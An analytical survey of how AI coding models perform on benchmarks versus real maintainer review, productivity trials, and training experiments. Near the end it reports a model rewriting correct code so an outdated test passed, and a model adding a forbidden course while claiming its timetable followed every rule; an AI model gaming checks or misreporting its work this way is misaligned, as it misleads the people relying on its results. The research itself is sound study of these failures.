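One successful patch added a function that cuts text between visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes stays whole. METR found it functionally equivalent to the human version. But the agent wrote its own code to count the characters, although the library already had a function for that, and added needless input checks. Its tests, documentation and formatting also fell short. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix all this.

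A patch for Hypothesis failed in a way closer to the calendar example. Hypothesis generates sample values of a given data type, and a user wanted it to accept type aliases, which are second names for existing types. The agent's code accepted them, but Hypothesis also lets users register their own rules for generating a type's values, and the code ignored any rule registered for an alias. The issue didn't mention such rules, but a maintainer's comment recommended copying the way Hypothesis handled a similar feature, which gave the agent a clue.

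METR estimated that the reviewed patches needed 42 more minutes of work on average, and that those that had passed the tests needed 26. Twenty-six minutes is a third of the time the maintainers had originally taken, so an unmergeable patch could still save some effort. These estimates are rough guesses by people who did not maintain either project, and four passing patches are too few to show how common each fault is. In those four, though, the agent had mostly written working code and left out the other things that a large project with strict standards requires.

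### What maintainers did with passing patches

For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, mixed with 47 human-written patches from the projects themselves. The AI patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The changes were small. Human versions averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the August 2025 study.

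METR relaxed the review in one respect by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. It also adjusted for their strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which they accepted human patches. Even then, the share of issues for which they would have merged a model's patch was on average 24 percentage points below the share for which the patch passed the benchmark's tests. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so these differences may reflect the reviewers more than the code.

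The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but were of poor quality, either badly written or ignoring the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that had passed without fixing the issue. Many of Claude Opus 4's patches failed only on quality where an earlier model would have got the patch wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on it than Anthropic's models.

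The Claude models' problems were therefore shifting from code that didn't work to working code that didn't meet a particular project's standards. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems, which is plausible for conventions that someone has written down.

METR also expressed the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments in working time, by estimating how long a person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when completion was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. SWE-bench tasks don't vary enough in length to make either estimate precise, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

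### From a benchmark score to a merge rate

Suppose a model scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified, passing the tests on 60 of 100 issues. Subtracting METR's average gap of 24 points gives an acceptance rate that is 36% of the human rate. The maintainers accepted 68 of every 100 human patches, so they would merge about 25 of the model's patches as first submitted (36% of 68 is about 24.5). Subtracting METR's unadjusted gap of 35 points from 60 also gives 25.

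The 36% is the fairer figure for comparing the model with people, because the same reviewers judged both. The 25% is more useful to a project that wants to know how many patches will need no further work.

This calculation becomes unreliable at today's scores. If the gap were still 24 points, a model that scores 95% would reach 71% of the human rate. If maintainers instead still accepted 36 of every 60 passing patches, after the same adjustment, it would reach only 57%. METR's data include no recent models, so they can't show which figure is closer. Merge rates appeared to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, too uncertain to show a trend either way.

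### Timing developers with and without AI

A rejected patch can still be useful to a developer who knows how to finish it. METR tested this kind of use in a trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers and outside experts had greatly overestimated how much it would help.

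The trial timed whole tasks, so it cannot show whether the developers lost time on faulty code, explaining what they wanted, or checking the result. METR took its 18 issues from the same trial and thinks the repairs needed on those issues help explain the slowdown.

The trial's results are dated because the tools it tested are well over a year old. In August 2025 METR began a larger version with 57 developers, including ten from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to help. The returning developers took 18% less time with it (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

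METR does not trust these estimates, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some would not take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers expected AI to help most with the missing tasks, so the true speedup is probably larger than the measured one. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

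Asking people directly is easier but has its own problems. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the trial had been.

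### A company that asked for twice as many changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a public target in June 2025 for engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. The company paid for as much AI as they wanted. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

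The company reached that point in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90% of them as written by AI. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 46%. Two other statistical methods gave gains of about 14% and 18% that could be due to chance, though the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

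The developers did not split their work into smaller pieces, although a target like this gives people a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the increase was largest for features and bug fixes. Working more days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

Human reviewers could not keep up with pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers rose by only half. Each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI reviewer checked 84%, up from about 19%. People also commented less often when they did review. They left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

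The shortfall here came after the code was written. The company did not have to revert or repair merged changes more often than before, so the shortfall has done no visible damage so far. However, these coarse measures would miss a change that works today but makes the code harder to modify next year.

AI also seems to have helped much less with old code. Adopting it raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. This may be because old codebases have more unwritten history for a model to get wrong, or because the company's older repositories also used older technology. The data do not separate the two explanations. METR's trial also took place in mature projects.

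### More code, few more releases

A merged change does little good until it reaches users. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang traced developers' output through to published releases. According to a September 2026 account from MIT Sloan, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

At the upper figure, activity is 2.8 times its old level and releases are 1.3 times theirs, so each release involves about 2.2 times as much coding as before. Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), a company blog post on the May working paper, reports a larger gap. Among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, autonomous agents produced 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. The numbers may differ because lines of code are only one measure of activity, or because the researchers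 revised their estimates over the summer.

Hyrax concludes that review is the bottleneck. That fits what happened at the company He and colleagues studied, but a count of releases can't prove it. Teams may publish on a fixed schedule and put more into each version, or write experimental code they never meant to ship. The flat downloads suggest that demand may be another limit. If people don't want much more software than they already have, part of the difficulty would be knowing what is worth building.

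Any of these limits can cancel most of the benefit of faster coding. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, argues that if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed ceiling. For example, a release might take 20 days, five for coding and 15 for deciding what to build, reviewing it and trying it out. If AI made the coding instantaneous, the release would still take 15 days, so the team could publish only a third more often. That is close to the 30% increase, although Demirer and his colleagues' figures do not show that developers divide their time this way.

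### Models doing Epoch's own work

Epoch AI has had people judge the work of the most recent leading models, in a test that covers far more than software. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standard they apply to colleagues. The models had to find the relevant background themselves. The test included 11 tasks and six models, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with average scores of 65%.

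A second round in November included their successors. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

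An average of 82% without a single success is similar to the near-misses on DeepSWE, but the remaining faults were harder to specify than a failing test. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They had a little trouble writing code, but mostly failed to judge what a good result would look like.

The models also chose their own output over better work by people. Contest systems gain much from checking their own programs and discarding the bad ones, but a model that misjudges quality like this cannot improve its research articles that way.

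### Faster research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from the same month, seems to point the other way. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration is due to AI.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's benchmark index have been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled,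 it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's contribution.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

The estimate is compatible with the disappointing results elsewhere because it covers only tasks specified clearly enough for a benchmark to score. A model can get better at such tasks twice as fast while its patches still need a maintainer's corrections. A model also doesn't have to finish a job unaided to speed up research. Anthropic's staff can spend 20 minutes fixing a patch that is nearly right and run their experiment that afternoon.

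AI research probably suits this way of working better than most software does. Many experiments produce a number within hours or days, such as a benchmark score or the speed of a training run, and the researcher who wanted the code is usually the person who judges it. Code for an experiment may never need documentation, a release or a stranger's approval. If so, the delays that He et al. and Demirer et al. found would matter less, at least for now. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that it saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further.

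Models are also likely to improve fastest on well-specified tasks, for a reason METR raised in 2025. Reinforcement learning relies on quick, automatic scores, which maintainers can't provide. METR suggested that AI judges might help if they could give useful scores for messier work, but Epoch's finding that models overrate their own output is a reason for caution.

But there is little direct evidence that open work is falling behind. METR's comparison of merge rates with test scores was too noisy to establish a trend, and its estimate for Anthropic has no equivalent for tasks that only people can judge. Epoch's best score rose by 17 points between its October and November reports, so if the two rounds are comparable, models are also improving quickly at work without a fixed test. Progress on such work takes longer to measure because someone has to read the results.

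## What contest training did for repository work: DeepSeek-R1 and its contemporaries

OpenAI's o3 improved at both contests and repository issues, but OpenAI published little about its training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed more about DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. R1 was far better at contests than DeepSeek's previous model but only modestly better at resolving issues. Later in 2025, Nvidia published scores for several small models after each stage of training, including a stage that used only contest problems.

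### A large gain in contests and a small one in repositories

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering. V3 had a Codeforces rating of 1134, ahead of 58.7% of human competitors, while R1 reached 2029, ahead of 96.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, V3 resolved 42.0% of the issues and R1 resolved 49.2%. R1 therefore gained about 0.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified for every 100 points of Codeforces rating, less than half the rate of OpenAI's models between GPT-4o and o3.

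DeepSeek's researchers attribute this to the time it takes to check repository work, which slows RL. They therefore did little large-scale RL on software engineering, and they call their training data for it "very limited". They expected the next version to do better.

This explanation is plausible, but R1's training was less one-sided than its scores suggest. The RL data included 17,000 contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from real GitHub issues, 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Contest problems were about a fifth of the tasks with checkable answers. Practice in mathematics and logic may have raised R1's Codeforces rating, and the bug-fixing tasks may account for some or all of its 7.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified.

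V3 is also an imperfect baseline for R1, because DeepSeek trained the two separately from the same pretrained model. Scores from the stages of R1's own training are more useful.

| Stage | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples | 1534 | 39.6% |
| RL on reasoning problems | 1687 | 44.6% |
| New fine-tuning on broader data, including software engineering | 1746 | 45.6% |
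| RL on reasoning problems and general requests | 2029 | 49.2% |

The two RL stages raised the SWE-bench score by 5.0 and 3.6 points, so RL training helped with repository issues. But both stages mixed contest problems with other tasks, and the scores don't show which part of the mixture helped.

### Six models and one outlier

Guo and colleagues also list scores for four models from other companies. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. In the table below, d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

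| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o1 | 2061 (1st) | 48.9% (3rd) | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2029 (2nd) | 49.2% (2nd) | 0 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 1820 (3rd) | 41.6% (5th) | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1134 (4th) | 42.0% (4th) | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 759 (5th) | 38.8% (6th) | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 717 (6th) | 50.8% (1st) | 5 |

For n models without ties, the coefficient is

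ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The squared differences add up to 4 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 1 + 25 = 34, so ρ = 1 − 204/210, or about 0.03. Taken at face value, this correlation means that a model's contest rating gave no information about how well it resolved issues.

However, 25 of the 34 come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was worst at contests and best at repository issues. The coefficient for the other five models is 0.8. Six models are too few to establish a general correlation, but some of the pairs are striking. Claude resolved more issues than o1, although its contest rating was more than 1,300 points lower. The small reasoning model o1-mini was rated almost 700 points above V3 at contests but did slightly worse on issues.

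Anthropic had different priorities from OpenAI and DeepSeek. In February 2025 it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model that could reason at length. According to *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and moved its focus to tasks that businesses bring to language models. It claimed the best result of any model on SWE-bench Verified and gave no Codeforces rating. A company could therefore lead in repository work without making contests a priority. But "somewhat less" may still have been a good deal of contest practice, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't show that such practice is useless.

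The same pattern appeared at the end of the year. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports Codeforces ratings and SWE-bench Verified scores for four models. The model with the lowest Codeforces rating, 1480, had the highest SWE-bench score, 77.2%. The other three ranked in the same order on both tests, with Codeforces ratings from 2386 to 2708 and SWE-bench scores from 73.1% to 76.2%.

### Why one company's models rise together

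A chart that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, looks very different.

| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 2719 | 68.1% |
| o3 | 2706 | 69.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2622 | 62.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2516 | 60.7% |
| o3-mini | 2073 | 49.3% |

The rankings differ only in the order of the top two, which gives a coefficient of 0.9. Two random rankings of five models would agree at least this closely about once in 24 tries.

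A company's training data, RL methods and harnesses tend to improve together, as with OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to o3. A larger or newer model then scores higher on both contest and repository tests, even if practice on one does nothing for the other. Different companies have different priorities, so the two scores can diverge across their models.

Differences in age have a similar effect. Suppose we rank three old models and three new ones on two tests. Every new model beats every old one on both tests, but within each generation the models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The Spearman coefficient for all six is still 0.54, because the new models are better on both tests.

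Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own analysis of benchmark scores, in which the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. So a test's subject makes surprisingly little difference to how models rank on it, at least when the models span several years.

Researchers have also looked for a common factor behind all the scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores, called a component, that accounts for the most variation between models, then finds further components unrelated to the earlier ones. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied it to 39 models and 14 benchmarks and found that the scores were strongly and positively related, much like people's scores on different intelligence tests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark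 Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single component accounts for about half the variation, and mathematics tests and SWE-bench Verified both have positive weights in it.

Epoch's second component is much weaker and only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at tasks such as operating a computer and poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, including 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title. SWE-bench Verified is not among the benchmarks with the largest weights in this component, so the component provides little direct evidence about repository issues.

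Epoch considers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on improving each of them. Epoch treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation. I think R1's results also support it, since R1 lagged on repository work, where DeepSeek had done little training. But correlations between scores across finished models fit either explanation. Telling them apart requires changing the training and seeing which scores change.

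### One kind of training at a time

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this. They trained Nvidia models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in one domain after another and tested them after each stage. The contest stage used 9,800 problems with all-or-nothing scoring. They measured contest skill with LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems.

This table shows how each stage changed the percentage scores of two models. The SWE-bench columns refer to SWE-bench Verified.

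| Stage, in order | 8B, LiveCodeBench | 8B, SWE-bench | 14B, LiveCodeBench | 14B, SWE-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score after fine-tuning | 56.7 | 26.1 | 63.1 | 34.5 |
| RL on human preferences | +10.5 | +2.1 | +9.2 | +4.3 |
| RL on following instructions | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| RL on mathematics | +0.7 | +2.3 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| RL on contest problems | +4.1 | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.1 |
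| RL on repository issues | −0.4 | +5.6 | −0.2 | +3.5 |
| Final score | 71.1 | 37.2 | 74.6 | 43.1 |

The contest stage improved contest scores but barely helped with repository issues. A third model, another version with 8 billion parameters, gained 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.8 on SWE-bench. The average SWE-bench gain across the three models was about 0.6 points, or three of the 500 issues. Each score is an average of four runs, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, and chance could easily produce gains this small. The repository stage improved SWE-bench scores and left contest scores about the same.

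RL on human preferences, in which a second model scores each answer according to what people tend to prefer, helped more with contests than any other training stage. Wang and colleagues had removed mathematics and contest problems from this stage because they did not trust the second model's scores on them. LiveCodeBench scores still rose by about ten points, and SWE-bench scores rose by two to four.

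The researchers think this happened because the training made answers less repetitive and long-winded, so more of the reasoning fitted within the length limit. That would be a real improvement, but it wouldn't teach the model anything about algorithms or repositories. R1's RL might have helped with SWE-bench in the same general way, which is a reason to interpret its results cautiously.

These results still don't fairly measure everything contest training can do. Before any RL, the researchers had fine-tuned the models on 2.8 million solutions to coding problems, many of them from contests, and on 127,000 examples of repairing code from repositories. The contest stage therefore added relatively little practice. If contest training teaches skills useful for repository work, the models may have picked up most of them during fine-tuning.

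Wang and colleagues may also have missed some of the benefit because they used a version of Agentless, a harness whose fixed steps would give a model few chances to use any new skill at testing its ideas or recovering from mistakes. The same contest training might help more in an agentic harness, where the model decides what to read and run.

Slow checking was as big a problem for Nvidia as for DeepSeek. Running each patch in its own container had limited earlier projects to about 10,000 distinct tasks, so Wang and colleagues scored patches without running them. This is less reliable than using a test suite, but the RL stage that used it produced the largest SWE-bench gain of any RL stage for the 8-billion-parameter model in the table, and the second largest for the 14-billion-parameter model.

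### Small models with gold-medal scores

Nvidia fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1 with 671 billion parameters. After training, the smaller model beat R1-0528 on LiveCodeBench, 74.6% to 73.3%, but scored well below it on SWE-bench Verified, 43.1% to 57.6%. A small model could apparently catch up much more easily at contests than at repository work, perhaps because repository issues depend more on broad knowledge of libraries and programming conventions.

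The successor models show a wider split. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The model scored at gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI, with 439.28 points, and on the ICPC World Finals, with 10 of 12 problems solved. The table compares it with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of similar size from Alibaba.

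| Test | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IOI 2025, points out of 600 | 439.28 | 348.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.2% | 74.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50.2% | 69.2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that Cascade 2 needs more knowledge from pretraining and more RL on agentic tasks, neither of which its contest training had made up for. The contest training doesn't seem to have done any harm, though. Cascade 2 beat Nemotron-3-Nano, which Nvidia had already built from the same pretrained model, by 19 points on LiveCodeBench and 11 on SWE-bench Verified. The 11-point lead is not evidence that contests helped, since Cascade 2's training also included more than 500,000 software engineering examples.

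According to Yang and colleagues, the only other model with public weights that had reached gold-medal level at both contests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad was DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant of DeepSeek's V3.2. It would be interesting to compare Speciale with the ordinary V3.2 on repository issues, because they come from the same company and generation. But the 73.1% in DeepSeek's table is for the ordinary V3.2, which has a lower contest rating, so it can't show what happened to Speciale's repository skills.

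*CWM* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to predict what code does when it runs. The training data included line-by-line records of Python programs running and three million records of an AI agent working in repositories. Meta then ran RL on contest-style coding, mathematics and software engineering together, rather than in separate stages as Nvidia had.

CWM scored 68.6% on LiveCodeBench and 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The original R1 scored 65.9% on LiveCodeBench problems from roughly the same period, but only 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The 17-point gap on SWE-bench exaggerates CWM's advantage, because part of it comes from writing several patches for each issue and choosing one. Even so, CWM is about a twentieth of R1's size, and it scored about as well on contest problems and probably did better on repository work, after far more repository training. Because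 Meta trained CWM on everything at once, its results cannot show how much the contest problems contributed.

### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek's next generations largely closed the gap that R1 left. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro, the larger of two new models, reached a Codeforces rating of 3206 when reasoning for as long as possible, which would rank it 23rd among human contestants. V4-Pro also resolved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified.

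| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench gain per 100 rating points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1134 | 42.0% | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2029 | 49.2% | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2386 | 73.1% | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3206 | 80.6% | 0.9 |

Most of the repository gain came between R1 and V3.2, when the contest rating rose least. We would expect this if DeepSeek had followed its plan to train more on software engineering. If repository skill came mainly from contest skill, the last column should be fairly steady, and it isn't.

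But the harness also changed. DeepSeek tested R1 with Agentless and V3.2 with an in-house harness, and a similar switch had raised o3-mini's score by 22 points. The Codeforces ratings also come from different sets of contests. DeepSeek used ten second-division rounds for R1 and 14 first-division rounds for V4, with ten submissions allowed per problem for V4.

For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding, agentic tasks and other domains, each with its own fine-tuning and RL, rather than relying on one skill to produce another. It then combined more than ten of these experts into one model by having that model write its own answers and training its predictions towards those of the expert for each kind of task. The researchers say this avoids much of the performance loss that often comes from mixing domains in RL.

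V4-Pro can answer immediately, or after reasoning for a short or a long time. Comparing these modes shows how much reasoning helps the same model on each kind of task.

| Test | No reasoning | High | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.8% | 89.8% | 93.5% |
| Codeforces rating | not reported | 2919 | 3206 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.1% | 54.4% | 55.4% |

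Raising the model's reasoning from none to the maximum removed 85% of its failures on LiveCodeBench but only about 27% on SWE-bench Verified. One reason may be that an agent in a repository can run the code, read the error and try again, so it has less need to work everything out beforehand. Some of the remaining failures may also come from missing information or faulty tests, which more reasoning can't fix. Long reasoning made models like R1 so strong at contests, so its smaller effect on repository work helps explain why their scores there rose more slowly.

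V4-Pro's lead over other companies' models on Codeforces also didn't hold on SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSeek gives Codeforces ratings for three models, and V4-Pro's was the highest, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 3168 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3052. On SWE-Bench Pro, V4-Pro came fifth of six with 55.4%, although the scores ranged only from 54.2% to 58.6%.

DeepSeek also tested V4-Pro on work from its own engineers. It collected about 200 difficult tasks, including new features, bug fixes and diagnosis, and kept 30 for which people had written scoring guides. V4-Pro passed 67% of them, against 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning, a difference of one task. In a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers who used V4-Pro for coding, 52% said it was ready to be their main coding model and another 39% leaned that way. Their complaints included trivial mistakes and misreadings of vague requests, which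 contests give a model little practice in handling.

### A cleaner experiment

None of these developers isolated the effect of contest training. Nvidia came closest, but its models had already been trained on large amounts of contest and repository data, and each stage started from a model that another stage had produced.

A better experiment would start with several copies of one model and give them all the same short training in using a harness, since a model that can't open a file would fail every issue however well it programs. One group of copies would then do RL on contest problems, a second on mathematics, a third on repository issues, and a fourth on simple tasks that reward only concise, complete answers. Every group would use the same amount of computation. The researchers would repeat each kind of training several times, because two runs with the same data can produce different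 results.

All the models would then attempt the same new repository issues with the same tools and limits. Four runs on 500 issues would be too few to detect a one-point effect reliably, so the test would need more issues or many more runs. Maintainers could also review a sample of the patches without knowing which model wrote them, in case contest training affects the quality of code that passes its tests.

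The group trained for concise answers matters because of what Nvidia found with human preferences. If the contest group did no better than that group, its gains would probably have little to do with programming. If it beat that group but only matched the mathematics group, its gains would probably come from general practice in reasoning. A clear lead over both would be good evidence that contests teach something about code that is useful in repositories. The repository group would show how much more a model gains by practising repository work directly.

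Meta has released CWM's weights from before and after its fine-tuning and RL, so outside researchers could run a version of this experiment. Those models were trained on millions of records of repository work, so the result would show what contest practice adds to a model that can already work in a codebase. A company faces the same question when it chooses what to train on next.

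## Office-work training that improved software engineering

Training on contest problems did little to improve Nvidia's models at repository work, but training on office work seems to have helped another model. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on 363 long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells this kind of training data and so benefits if people believe the result.

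### Two stages of training

In each task, the model is given documents, spreadsheets, calendars and other services, and must produce a finished piece of work. A successful attempt usually takes 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. A program checks the resulting files against a list of criteria.

The starting model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, rarely completed such a task, so RL with a pass-or-fail reward would have taught it very little. Training therefore began with supervised fine-tuning. Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 attempted the same 363 tasks, and Qwen learned to imitate 3,000 attempts that had scored above 0.9. In the second stage, RL, Qwen made eight attempts at each task, and the reward for each attempt was the fraction of the task's criteria that it met.

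*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same model, describes an extra rule for attempts that met fewer than half the criteria. Such attempts received a minimum reward of up to 0.40 for using tools and ending normally. For example, six tool calls and a normal ending guaranteed 0.35, so an attempt that met one criterion in ten received the same reward as one that met three. This rule encouraged the model to keep working and to finish, which could help with any long task.

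The companion paper also lists terminals and bash, a command-line language, among the training tools. Agents use the same tools in code repositories, so the office tasks had more in common with software engineering than their name suggests.

The trained model passed 11 of 40 office tasks held back from training, up from four. Its score on Toolathlon, an outside test of long tasks with many tools, rose from 22.2% to 31.8%. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of difficult command-line work, rose only from 44.9% to 47.7%, a gain of two or three tasks.

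### Four behaviours

Ritchie and colleagues attribute the improvement to "goal-directed execution", by which they mean staying on track through a long task with many parts. They divide it into four behaviours and illustrate how each can fail when an agent reviews a company's software subscriptions:

- Forming goals means choosing the right next step. Converting every contract to a monthly cost makes them easier to compare but can hide that an annual one renews automatically next week.
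- Building a picture of the state means gathering the relevant facts and keeping them. An agent may notice that automated accounts do most of the work in one tool, then count only human logins and conclude that nobody needs it.
- Keeping to higher goals means not sacrificing the overall aim to solve a local problem. Cancelling a cheap tool may meet the budget but break another tool that depends on it.
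- Verifying means checking the result against the right evidence. A list made from the finance workbook can be consistent and still omit subscriptions that staff paid for on their own cards.

One SWE-Bench Pro task shows the third behaviour in a repository. The model had to change a parser for CLIXML, a format that PowerShell uses for its output, so that it kept control characters such as line endings. The original model wrote this correctly. It then ran an old test that passed only if the parser removed a line ending, and changed its code to make the test pass. The trained model identified the test as a check of the old behaviour and kept its code.

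The original model made a similar mistake on an office task. It had to plan a student's timetable using only second-year courses, and it correctly ruled out a first-year statistics course. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it added that course and reported that the timetable followed all the rules. The trained model moved a different course instead.

The researchers found these cases by studying tasks that only the trained model passed. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to trace each failure to its cause, then checked its reports against the records. This method can show what a success looked like, but not how common each behaviour was. They did not study the tasks that only the original model passed, where the trained model may have made the same kinds of mistake.

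Counts over all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks give a broader picture.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands for finding or reading information, per attempt | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Share of retrieved text that repeated earlier text | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Files changed that the human solution also changed | 2.69 | 3.08 |
| Lines added | 415.5 | 111.7 |
| Attempts that ran a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
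| Attempts that edited code again after a test passed | 5.9% | 12.9% |

The clearest change is that about 262 more attempts included a test. The model solved only about 42 more tasks, however, so running tests was far from enough by itself.

The large fall in added lines is harder to interpret, because a few very long patches can dominate an average. If one original attempt in 20 had left behind 6,000 lines of stray files, those files alone would have raised the average by 300 lines. Median patch sizes would show whether ordinary patches also became shorter.

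### Tasks gained and lost

The two scores correspond to about 150 and 192 solved tasks, a net gain of 42. Ritchie and colleagues count 77 newly solved tasks, so the trained model must have failed about 35 that it could solve before. Training therefore changed the outcome on about 112 tasks, nearly a third of them for the worse.

If training made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely. A paired test compares them:

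z = (77 − 35) / √(77 + 35) = 42 / 10.6 ≈ 4.0.

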